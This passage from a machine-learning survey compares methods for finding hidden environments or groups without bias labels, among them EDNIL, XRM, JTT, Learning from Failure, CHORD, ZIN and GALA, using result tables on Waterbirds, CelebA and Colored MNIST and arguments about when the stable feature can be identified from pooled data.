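HRM selects among given columns of data, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it by clustering on learned features with kernel regression. This takes a lot of computation for large datasets and networks. Huang and colleagues tested the kernelised method on Colored MNIST using only 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Its accuracy on reversed colours was 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points over ten runs.

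### One network with a head for each environment

Huang and colleagues replace the clusters with a neural network, in a method called EDNIL. The network computes shared features and passes them to several output layers, or heads, one per environment. Each example goes to the head that predicts its label best. With $\ell_e$ for the loss of head $e$ on an example and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharp the choice is, the probability of environment $e$ is

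$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell_e/\tau)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(-\ell_{e'}/\tau)}.$$

The training objective combines three terms. The first makes each head better at predicting its own examples and worse at predicting those of the other heads, so that the environments become more distinct. The second discourages any dependence between environment and label, which rules out the split by class label. The third penalises differences between environments in the risk of an invariant model trained alongside the network, so that the split doesn't depend on features that model already treats as stable.

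The second term was essential. On a version of Adult-Confounded with 90% and 10% in place of 94% and 6%, EDNIL reached 77.5% accuracy when the correlations reversed. Without the second term, the environments followed the class labels exactly and accuracy fell to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. Without the third term, accuracy was 72.5%.

The same term might cause trouble if the proportion of each class differed between the correct environments. The Waterbirds dataset does not have this problem, because waterbirds make up 23% of the training pictures both when bird and background match and when they don't.

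The table gives accuracy in the hardest test condition of each dataset. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The wording of the second sentence alone often reveals the answer, and the hardest examples are those where it suggests the wrong answer. The last row shows IRM with environments built from the known bias.

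| Method | Adult-Confounded | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.7% | 21.7% | 72.8% | 52.6% |
| EIIL | 70.2% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 51.7% |
| EDNIL | 77.5% | 75.2% | 78.6% | 54.5% |
| IRM with known bias | 78.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 56.9% |

The Colored MNIST results are higher than in other papers partly because 20% of the labels were flipped instead of 25%. On this dataset, EDNIL matches IRM with known bias, and it comes close on Adult-Confounded. It gains 5.8 points over ERM on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.3, but only 1.9 on SNLI, where the bias arose naturally from how people wrote the sentences. Even with the bias known, IRM gained just 4.3 points on SNLI, so better environments alone could not have achieved much more.

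EDNIL also starts from an ERM model, but its Waterbirds results depended much less than EIIL's on the number of ERM training steps. Extra heads did little harm on Colored MNIST, since they received almost no examples.

### Making the reference model more biased

Other designs keep the reference model but make it rely more heavily on the spurious feature, for example by changing its loss. Generalised cross-entropy is $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient equals that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient and one at $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that an easy cue already predicts.

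This loss can also be combined with a split that changes during training. The reference model starts on a random half of the data. After each pass, the examples whose labels it gives a probability above one half become its next training set, and the rest become the second environment. The model never trains on the examples it has assigned to the second environment, so it has less opportunity to memorise them.

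Pezeshki and colleagues address memorisation by judging each example with a network that was not trained on it. They point out that earlier methods depend on stopping the reference model's training at the right moment. In their Waterbirds illustration, an earlier method reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% with perfect timing and 68% without it. Finding the right moment usually takes validation images with bias labels, which inferring environments is meant to make unnecessary.

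Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), trains two networks as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each.
2. At every step, let each network predict the labels of the half it does not train on.
3. If a prediction is confident and wrong, replace the example's label with the predicted one, with a probability that rises with confidence. The other network then trains on the new label.
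4. After training, compare both networks' predictions with the original labels. Examples that either network gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

For two classes and a confidence of $p$, the probability of replacement is $2p - 1$. If both networks predict Colored MNIST labels from colour with a confidence of 0.85, a label that disagrees with the colour changes with probability 0.7, so the share of disagreeing labels falls from 15% to 4.5%. If the networks' confidence then rises to 0.955 to match the new share of agreeing labels, the next round reduces the disagreeing share to about 0.4%. The training labels gradually come to match the colour, and the networks become the pure colour model that EIIL needs.

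Pezeshki and colleagues also use the replacements to choose settings without bias labels, by keeping the pair of networks with the most replaced labels at the end of training. The final rule also applies to validation images, so the inferred groups can substitute for human annotations when tuning the second stage.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with group DRO, averaged over ten runs. The first column uses only class labels as groups. MultiNLI is another set of sentence pairs, and MetaShift and ImagenetBG contain photographs.

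| Dataset | Class labels only | Human annotations | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImagenetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM's eight-point lead over human annotations comes entirely from Colored MNIST. The human annotations for that dataset are its original environments, and no weighting of them can bring the reliability of colour below 80%. Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for human annotations. XRM's 79.5% is still a strong result for a method that uses no bias labels, and is about nine points above group DRO on class labels.

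The inferred groups worked less well with some other second stages. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups, 71.1% with human annotations and 65.4% with class labels. On Waterbirds, the same procedure gave 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human annotations.

XRM also depends on the networks learning the spurious feature before the stable one. A misleading background can cause a confident mistake on an unseen example, but so can a wrong label or an unusual bird. If the stable feature were easier to learn, the replacements would reinforce it instead, and choosing the networks with the most replaced labels could favour those that had learned the wrong split most thoroughly.

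## Debiasing by reweighting what a biased model gets wrong

On Adult-Confounded, most of EIIL's improvement came from splitting the data by a biased model's errors and weighting the two parts equally, with a smaller contribution from the invariance penalty. A family of simpler methods drops the penalty. These methods train one model that relies on the spurious feature, then train another with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. They need no bias or environment labels for training, though many still use bias labels to choose their settings.

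### Two models, in turn or side by side

*Just Train Twice* gives the shortest recipe, known as JTT:

1. Train an identification model by ERM for a limited number of steps, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a final model by ERM on a dataset that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.

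The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f(x), y).$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$ this is ordinary ERM. The limit on $T$ matters because a network that trains for too long can fit every example and leave the error set empty. Just Train Twice reports choosing $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and $T$ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with bias labels, and found those labels essential for tuning. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

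JTT keeps the error set fixed throughout the final training. An older method minimises conditional value at risk, the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and keeps updating which examples those are during training. JTT did substantially better in the same experiments. One possible reason is that as a model improves, the examples with the highest loss are increasingly the mislabelled ones, so a method that keeps updating its list will focus training on them.

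Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had already proposed training the two models side by side. Their biased network uses generalised cross-entropy, the loss described earlier that concentrates training on examples an easy cue already predicts. The other network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the debiased one gives it 0.7. The example then gets a weight of 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3, the weight is 0.71. Nobody has to choose an upweighting factor or decide when to stop the first model, because the weights change as both networks learn.

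Nam and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with one class per digit and no flipped labels. In the test images, every combination of digit and colour was equally common. When colour matched the digit in 95% of the training images, the method raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.4%. When it matched in 99.5%, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, while group DRO reached only 59.7% even with the bias labels. When they instead trained a network to predict the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, ERM was right on nearly every image, so there was no bias to correct.

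### How much extra weight the errors need

The first stage of JTT serves the same purpose as the first stage of EIIL, as the JTT paper points out, but the two methods differ in their second stage. On pooled Colored MNIST, a colour-only model misclassifies the 7,500 images out of 50,000 whose colour does not match their label, and these images form the "disagree" environment of EIIL's inferred split. The best pooled predictor, which also uses the digit, makes the same errors because it follows the colour whenever the two cues conflict.

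JTT multiplies the weight of the 7,500 images by $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. Colour then agrees with the label in a share

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.15\,\lambda_{\text{up}}}$$

of the weighted data, and the best predictor gives colour the log-odds $\ln(5.67/\lambda_{\text{up}})$. The digit keeps its log-odds of 1.10, because it is right in 75% of the images in either set. The table shows the result for several factors.

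| Upweighting factor | Colour agrees with label, after weighting | Log-odds given to colour | Accuracy where colour agrees and disagrees | Loss where colour agrees and disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1.73 | 100% and 0% | 0.15 and 1.52 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.64 | 75% and 75% | 0.36 and 0.84 |
| 5.67 | 50% | 0 | 75% and 75% | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| 10 | 36% | −0.57 | 75% and 75% | 0.81 and 0.38 |
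| 20 | 22% | −1.26 | 0% and 100% | 1.20 and 0.22 |

Upweighting the biased model's errors makes colour uninformative only at a factor of 5.67, which equal weighting of EIIL's two environments produces automatically. A smaller factor leaves some of the bias, and a larger one teaches the model to associate each colour with the opposite label. Accuracy is less sensitive to the factor than loss is, since the model's decisions follow the digit for any factor between about 1.9 and 17.

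The table also shows why JTT needs bias labels for tuning. As with IRM's penalty weight, choosing the factor by average accuracy on ordinary validation images would select ERM, because a factor of 1 scores 85% there and a factor of 5.67 only 75%. The usual test environment, with colour reversed in 90% of images, favours too large a factor, because a factor of 20 would score 90% there, against 75% for the best invariant predictor. Worst-group accuracy rules out both 1 and 20, but it can't be used to choose between 3 and 10.

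The right factor also depends on how accurately the error set captures the disagreeing images. If the identification model memorises 6,000 of the 7,500 disagreeing images, only 1,500 remain in the error set, and the factor has to rise from 5.67 to about 24. On Waterbirds, a perfect error set would need a factor of about 19, because images with the common background outnumber those with the rare one by about 19 to 1 in both classes.

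The automatic weights in *Learning from Failure* do not reliably match the right factor either. On pooled Colored MNIST, generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ would make a colour-only network 99.7% confident instead of 85%. If the second network used only the digit, images whose colour disagrees with the label would then get on average about 108 times the weight of those whose colour agrees, far more than is needed to reverse the correlation between colour and label. With ordinary cross-entropy for the biased network, the ratio would be 2.7. This problem does not arise in the version of the dataset that Nam and colleagues used, because the digit determines the label there and colour adds no information under any weighting.

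Group DRO can find the factor by itself if given the two sets as groups. It minimises the larger of the two losses in the last column, which is lowest at a factor of 5.67, where the losses are equal.

An invariance condition on the same split depends less on the upweighting factor, because the digit has the same relation to the label in both sets and colour has opposite relations, whatever weight each set has in the ordinary loss. When the loss is a weighted average over all the images and the IRMv1 penalty has a weight of 10, the best predictor near the digit-only solution gives colour log-odds of about 0.08 at an upweighting factor of 1, compared with 1.73 without the penalty. At a factor of 20, it gives about −0.07 instead of −1.26. The penalty therefore shrinks the error in either direction, and a user does not need to know that colour is wrong 15% of the time.

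The user has to choose a penalty weight instead. A small weight is enough on this split, but the penalty still creates a barrier for networks that start near zero, and it disappears when a network memorises its training labels. Reweighting also fails in that case, because multiplying a near-zero loss by 20 changes very little.

### Clustering, and retraining only the last layer

A network's internal features can reveal hidden groups, as its errors can. *GEORGE*, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a model by ERM, clusters its features to find subclasses within each class, and then applies group DRO with the clusters as groups. If an ERM network represents waterbirds on land differently from waterbirds on water, the clusters will roughly match the backgrounds, and group DRO can use them in place of background labels.

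GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy by up to 22 points over ERM. On CelebA, it improved on ERM but remained far behind group DRO with true labels. That gap nearly closed when the researchers clustered features from a separately pretrained network instead, so the difficulty lay in the ERM features rather than in clustering itself.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which assumes that an ERM network has learned both the stable and the spurious feature, and that only its last layer gives them the wrong weights. The method corrects these weights by retraining that layer on held-out images balanced by group. In the Colored MNIST example, this amounts to applying the exact factor of 5.67, because the bias labels show which images to balance.

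Last-layer retraining needs bias labels only for the images it retrains on, and it adds no new examples. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) argue that it performs poorly when the minority groups are extremely small. Their method uses bias labels throughout and generates new backgrounds for each object. It beat last-layer retraining by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and by 8.9 on MetaShift.

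For text, a language model can sometimes supply the missing groups. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) prompts one to write short programs that check whether an input contains a surface pattern, such as a negation. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edits each pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The patterns that pass serve as groups for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, retraining with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled demographic groups.

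### Recent ways to find the misleading cue

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 look for better evidence than a single model's errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use the position of each example in the feature space of a frozen ERM network:

1. Compute the average feature vector, or centroid, of each class.
2. Mark an example as a minority candidate if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own.
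3. Average the candidates and the other examples of a class separately, and take the midpoint as a corrected centroid.
4. Learn one scaling factor per feature that moves all examples towards the corrected centroid of their class.
5. Retrain the classifier on the scaled features, with equal numbers of candidates and other examples.

The second step marks the errors of a nearest-centroid classifier, so the method is closer to JTT than it first appears. It works only if the spurious feature is strong. In the model that Li and colleagues analyse, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the stable feature equals $y$, and the spurious feature is $B$ or $-B$ and has the same sign as $y$ with probability $\rho$. The split separates the groups exactly when

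$$B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1.$$

With $\rho = 0.85$, $B$ must exceed about 1.20. The centroid of the class with $y = 1$ then has a spurious coordinate of $0.7B$, although it would be zero in unbiased data. The candidates' spurious coordinates average $-B$ and the others' average $B$, so the midpoint of the two averages is zero, as in unbiased data.

On Waterbirds, scaling alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, balanced retraining alone reached 86.9%, and the two together reached 91.4%. The correction takes seconds once the features are available. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less useful against weak biases.

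Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small training set instead of reweighting the full one. They first train a spurious model $f_s$, and after each pass they weight every example by $\exp(-\ell/m)$, where $m$ is the median loss. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times that loss gets 0.00005, so the model concentrates on whatever is easiest. They then freeze it and train a core model $f_c$ to predict the label from the combined score

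$$f_c(x) + \log f_s(x).$$

Since the frozen model already contributes its prediction, the core model has to learn the rest. In the Colored MNIST example, a colour model with a confidence of 0.85 would supply log-odds of 1.73, and the best core model would add the digit's 1.10. But a colour model with a confidence of 0.997 would supply 5.78, and the core model would have to compensate by treating colour as evidence for the opposite label. Fazla and Hashemi do not use the core model as their final classifier, so this error would affect only which examples they select.

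The method scores each example by its average loss over training, once for the spurious model and once for the core model. Research on memorisation uses this average to estimate how far a network has to memorise an example, because it takes little compute. The method then clusters the spurious model's losses to separate the examples that the easy cue explains from those it does not. It selects as many as it can of the examples the cue does not explain, fills the remaining places from the rest according to the core model's losses, and trains an ordinary ERM model on the selected set.

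With 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the data. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The size of the selected set acts much like an upweighting factor. Ten per cent of Waterbirds is about 480 pictures, and 240 training pictures have a mismatched background, so a perfect selection at this size would contain almost equal numbers of matched and mismatched pictures.

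Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, try to identify the spurious attribute itself. They train a diffusion model that represents each image as a set of separate concepts. They then fit a simple classifier to these concepts and, using the images it classifies most confidently, select the concepts that contribute most to its decisions in both classes. Finally, they apply a threshold to those concepts to give every image an estimated bias label.

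The method uses these labels to train one branch of a network to predict the class and another to predict the estimated attribute. It removes from each branch's features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses, and trains both branches with group DRO. On CelebA, changing a selected concept altered the apparent gender in the generated portraits but left most other details unchanged. The estimated attribute was correct for about 80% to 99% of the training images in three of the four groups, but for only 50.3% in the fourth.

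The concepts account for only part of the method's performance. Zhao and colleagues also add groups inferred by XRM, a method from Pezeshki and colleagues. Without those groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.3% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 71.8% on MetaShift, where their ERM baseline scored 71.7%. When they varied how strongly training oversampled the minority groups, moderate oversampling worked best on all three datasets, though the best strength was different for Waterbirds than for CelebA and MetaShift. They attribute the drop in performance at higher strengths to overfitting.

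*Let Samples Speak* uses the ERM network's features both to suggest the groups and to correct the classifier. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps in a method called CHORD. Several frozen networks, pretrained in different ways, each split every class in two by distance to the centroids. CHORD then tests each split in the ERM network's features. It shrinks the features that differ between the two parts and keeps the misplaced examples that this moves back to their labelled class. Examples that more networks support get more weight when the classifier is retrained.

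On CelebA, the ERM network's own split gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.3%, and adding the pretrained networks' splits raised it to 89.1%. Replacing those added splits with random ones of the same size lowered it to 75.3%, so the pretrained networks supplied useful information. CHORD still cannot help if the ERM network never learned the stable feature.

CHORD also helped when the groups were defined in several ways at once. On a set of emotional speech recordings, Li and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy by sex, by race, by two divisions of age, and by sex and race combined. CHORD averaged 67.0% across these definitions, and ERM averaged 59.6%. Group DRO averaged 59.2% even with a separate model trained on the right group labels for each definition, though Li and colleagues did not tune these models.

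### Results and the labels behind them

The table compares worst-group accuracies. The rows for *Learning from Failure*, GEORGE and memorisation-guided selection come from Fazla and Hashemi, the row for diffusion-based concepts comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the others come from the CHORD paper. A dash means the source gives no result.

| Method | Bias labels for training | Bias labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
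|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | None | Validation data | 75.2% | – | – |
| JTT | None | Validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| GEORGE | None | None | 76.2% | – | – |
| Sample clustering (*Let Samples Speak*) | None | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| Memorisation-guided selection | None | None | 91.9% | – | – |
| Diffusion-based concepts | None | Validation data | 90.8% | 91.8% | – |
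| CHORD | None | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, for the last layer | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | All training data | Validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Papers do not always agree on which methods use bias labels. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT as using none, even for validation, which contradicts JTT's own description; the CHORD paper corrects this. Zhao and colleagues list their method among those without group information, but they report the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires bias labels to measure. They also use ViT-B/16, a larger pretrained network than the ResNet-50 used for most of the other image results.

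The Waterbirds results for sample clustering and CHORD are less impressive than they look. Both methods fit their corrections to the balanced validation images, and LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% with class-balanced retraining on the same images, without trying to find the bias. CelebA is a harder test because its validation set is skewed, and there the two newer methods score well above the 73.7% that retraining reached.

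On CivilComments, sample clustering and CHORD score about ten points higher than group DRO and last-layer retraining, although the latter two had the bias labels. Extra labels should not make a well-tuned method worse, so differences in tuning or training data probably explain much of this gap.

None of the four recent papers compares its method with IRM, and only Fazla and Hashemi include EIIL. On Waterbirds, they report 77.2% for EIIL and 91.9% for their selection method. On a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the class in 99.5% of training images, the scores are 72.8% and 83.4%. The EIIL scores come from earlier papers, and Fazla and Hashemi's class-balanced ERM baseline beats EIIL by four points on Waterbirds, so part of the 14.7-point difference there must come from the training setup. Zhao and colleagues' method beats XRM by 2.7 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but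 it also uses XRM's groups. No experiment in these papers applies an invariance penalty to the groups a method has found, so it is still unknown whether the penalty would improve results there, as it did on Adult-Confounded.

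## What must be assumed when no labels are given

Methods that find groups or environments in pooled data must assume something about how spurious features differ from stable ones, because the same pooled dataset can come from two sources in which different features are stable.

### The same pooled data from two different sources

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, use the two-feature model to show that the stable feature can't always be identified from pooled data alone. Each environment has a pair of error rates, the shares of examples in which the first and the second feature disagree with the label. If half the data come from an environment with rates (0.2, 0.1) and half from one with rates (0.2, 0.3), the first feature is stable and the pooled rates are (0.2, 0.2). If the environments instead have rates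 (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2), the second feature is stable, but the pooled rates are the same.

The two pools are statistically identical. In each, both features agree with the label in 64% of examples, only the first agrees in 16%, only the second in 16%, and neither in 4%. An algorithm that receives only pooled examples therefore has no basis for treating the two cases differently, however much data it has. If it relies on the first feature, its accuracy is 80% when that feature is stable, but falls to 10% if the feature is spurious and its error rate rises to 0.9. Following the features when they agree and guessing at random when they don't gives 45% accuracy after such a change, whichever feature is spurious. With environment labels, the algorithm can identify the stable feature, because only that feature has the same error rate in both environments.

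The error rates need not be equal for this to happen. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) start from Colored MNIST, where the digit has an error rate of 0.25 in both environments and colour has rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Pooling the environments gives rates of 0.25 for the digit and 0.15 for colour. The pool is the same if colour has a rate of 0.15 in both environments and the digit has rates of 0.2 and 0.3. They built this second dataset, called MCOLOR, and tested several methods on both. In each test environment, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

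| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST (digit stable) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (colour stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| *Learning from Failure* | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

An ERM model relies mostly on colour in both datasets, so EIIL separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label and then learns to predict from the digit. This works on the first dataset and fails on the second. Averaged over the two datasets, the three methods without environment labels all score below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, while IRM scores 75.6%.

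Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. They define the stable features $X_v$ as the direct causes of the label $Y$, and call the others $X_s$. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes another way to generate the same data, which is to draw the spurious features $X_s$ first, then a label that depends on them, then the remaining features. Here $X_s$ causes the label and so counts as stable. When there are several stable features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious ones.

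The theorem shows that a second process could have produced the same data, but not that this process is plausible. Someone who knows that annotators labelled the images by the digit's shape can rule out a process in which colour determines the label, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. Lin and colleagues compare the result with similar ones in causal discovery and in unsupervised learning of the separate factors behind images, where researchers also need either extra information or an assumption.

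### How time or location can restore the comparison

The extra information does not have to be an environment label. Many datasets record auxiliary variables $Z$ with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. These variables do not say where one environment ends and the next begins, so Lin and colleagues train a small network $\rho$ to decide. It turns $Z$ into a probability of belonging to each of $K$ environments. Their method, also called ZIN, then solves

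$$\min_{w, \Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\, w_1, \dots, w_K}\; R(w, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_k(w, \Phi) - R_k(w_k, \Phi) \right].$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary loss, and $R_k$ is the same loss with each example weighted by its probability of belonging to environment $k$. The bracket measures how much a classifier $w_k$ fitted to that environment alone improves on the shared classifier $w$. If the features have the same relation to the label in every environment, the improvement is zero. Training adjusts the network $\rho$ to find the split that makes the improvement largest, and adjusts the model's features to keep it small.

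EIIL also searches for the worst split, but it can put any example in either environment. ZIN has to treat two photographs with the same time and place alike. Lin and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose among given features, the method finds the stable ones under two conditions, which extend the entropy conditions described earlier from a single split to every split that $Z$ allows:

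1. No split based on $Z$ changes the relation between the stable features and the label.
2. For each spurious feature, at least one split based on $Z$ does change its relation to the label.

Both conditions are also necessary, under slightly different background assumptions. If the first fails, the method discards some of the stable features, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. The proof also assumes that every feature carries some information the others lack. It excludes cases where the stable features fully determine the label, because then no split can expose a spurious feature used alongside them. Lin and colleagues extend the result to linear mixtures of features but not to general neural networks.

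EIIL violates the first condition because its search can assign each example to any environment, so it could split the data by class label. It may still find a useful split, as it did on Colored MNIST, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

To choose $Z$, a user must know something about how the data arose. For example, the month in which someone photographed a cow is suitable if it affects the landscape but not how the animal's shape relates to its species. A direct cause or a direct effect of the label is unsuitable, because it carries information about the label that the stable features lack. As Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can check from the data whether a variable is suitable without knowing which features are stable. They add that, for graphs, suitable variables are often unavailable or expensive to obtain.

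In a land-cover experiment, ZIN did worse when $Z$ was poorly chosen. Lin and colleagues trained models to identify vegetation using satellite data from outside Africa, then tested them in Africa. ERM reached 58.3%, and ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$. Climate variables break the first condition because they help to predict vegetation directly, but ZIN still reached 62.5% with them. EIIL reached 64.8% without using location or climate variables.

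A second experiment used data on older houses to predict the prices of houses built after 1950, with the year of construction as $Z$. On the worst part of the test data, the mean squared error was 0.67 for ERM, 0.48 for ZIN and 1.39 for EIIL. When EIIL also received the year, its error rose to 1.42, so ZIN's advantage came from restricting the split to $Z$, not merely from having another variable.

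Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, do without separately recorded variables. Their method, TIVA, splits the data by attributes that are independent of the label, and they prove that this works under certain conditions on the data. For instance, it might split photographs by brightness if brightness differed between countries but not between cows and camels.

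It is not enough for a split to be independent of the label. In the pool with error rates (0.2, 0.2), whether the two features agree is independent of the label. But splitting on agreement makes both features look unstable, because each is right 94% of the time when they agree and 50% of the time when they disagree. Any guarantee for such a method must therefore exclude some datasets, as the impossibility theorem requires.

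### Environment inference on graphs

In a graph such as a molecule, the stable feature may be one subgraph, such as a functional group, and the spurious feature another, such as the scaffold it is attached to. Chen and colleagues examined methods that create or infer environments for such data.

Some methods create new environments by combining the supposedly stable part of one graph with the supposedly spurious part of another, while keeping the first graph's label. If the method has confused the two parts, this makes the problem worse. For example, if the stable and spurious parts have error rates of (0.25, 0.1) in one environment and (0.25, 0.2) in another, the method produces a new environment with rates of (0.5, 0.15). The stable part is then useless for predicting the label, while the spurious part predicts it correctly 85% of the time.

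Other methods, including MoleOOD and GIL, infer environments from the pooled graphs. Chen and colleagues tested these methods on four synthetic datasets with three classes. Each column heading gives the strength of the stable correlation in the training data, followed by the strength of the spurious correlation.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
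| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| ERM with an interpretable network | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% |
| MoleOOD | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
| GIL | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

MoleOOD scored below ERM on all four datasets, and EIIL scored below ERM on three. GIL scored below ordinary ERM on only one, but on three it scored slightly below ERM with an interpretable network, so its inferred environments added little. On eight more realistic datasets, ERM averaged 65.8, EIIL 64.1, GIL 63.7 and MoleOOD 61.8.

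GALA, Chen and colleagues' own method, trains an assistant model by ERM, separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, and looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. It averaged 73.6 on the realistic datasets. Most of its lead over ERM comes from graphs made from Colored MNIST, where it scored 68.9 and ERM scored 21.6. On the other seven datasets, it led ERM by an average of 2.2 points.

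Chen and colleagues justify GALA with two assumptions. The first is that the relation between each spurious subgraph and the label varies across the training environments. The second, which they call variation consistency, is that the same subgraph, spurious or stable, correlates more strongly with the label in every environment. The second assumption excludes their own example, in which the spurious feature is more reliable than the stable one in one environment and less reliable in the other.

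Variation consistency does not resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, although *GALA* claims that it does. Colour is more reliable than the digit in both environments of Colored MNIST and of MCOLOR, so both datasets satisfy the assumption, yet their pooled distributions are identical. *GALA*'s proof also requires that the spurious subgraphs in the two sets share no information once the label is known. Whether this holds depends on which feature the assistant model learns, so the proof still relies on an assumption about that model. The four synthetic datasets do not test the claim, because no two of them have the same pooled distribution with the roles of the invariant and spurious features reversed.

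### When the stable feature is the easier one

EIIL, XRM, *Just Train Twice* and *Learning from Failure* all need a first model that relies mainly on the spurious feature. The usual justification is that networks learn simple features first and that spurious features tend to be simple. Fazla and Hashemi express this as a condition:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the stable feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For a simplified model of a network in training, they prove that the examples then separate early on. The loss at the model's expected output is below $\ln 2$, the loss of a coin toss, if the spurious feature agrees with the label, and above it otherwise.

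The background must be more than 1.11 times as strong as the bird when $\alpha = 0.95$, as on Waterbirds. This threshold rises to 1.43 when $\alpha = 0.85$ and to 5 when $\alpha = 0.6$, so a weak spurious correlation is harder to find this way. To support the assumption, Fazla and Hashemi tracked a network's outputs for landbirds on land during training. Its response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone. They could make this comparison because they knew which part of the picture was spurious. The theory treats both strengths as unknown, so a user with a new dataset has no direct way to check the condition.

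An experiment in *ZIN* shows what happens as the condition weakens. Lin and colleagues simulated data in which the spurious feature became less reliable halfway through collection, while the stable feature's reliability stayed constant. The table orders their six settings by how far the spurious feature outperforms the stable one in the pooled data, and gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments. The figures in the first column hold if the two halves of the data are equally large.

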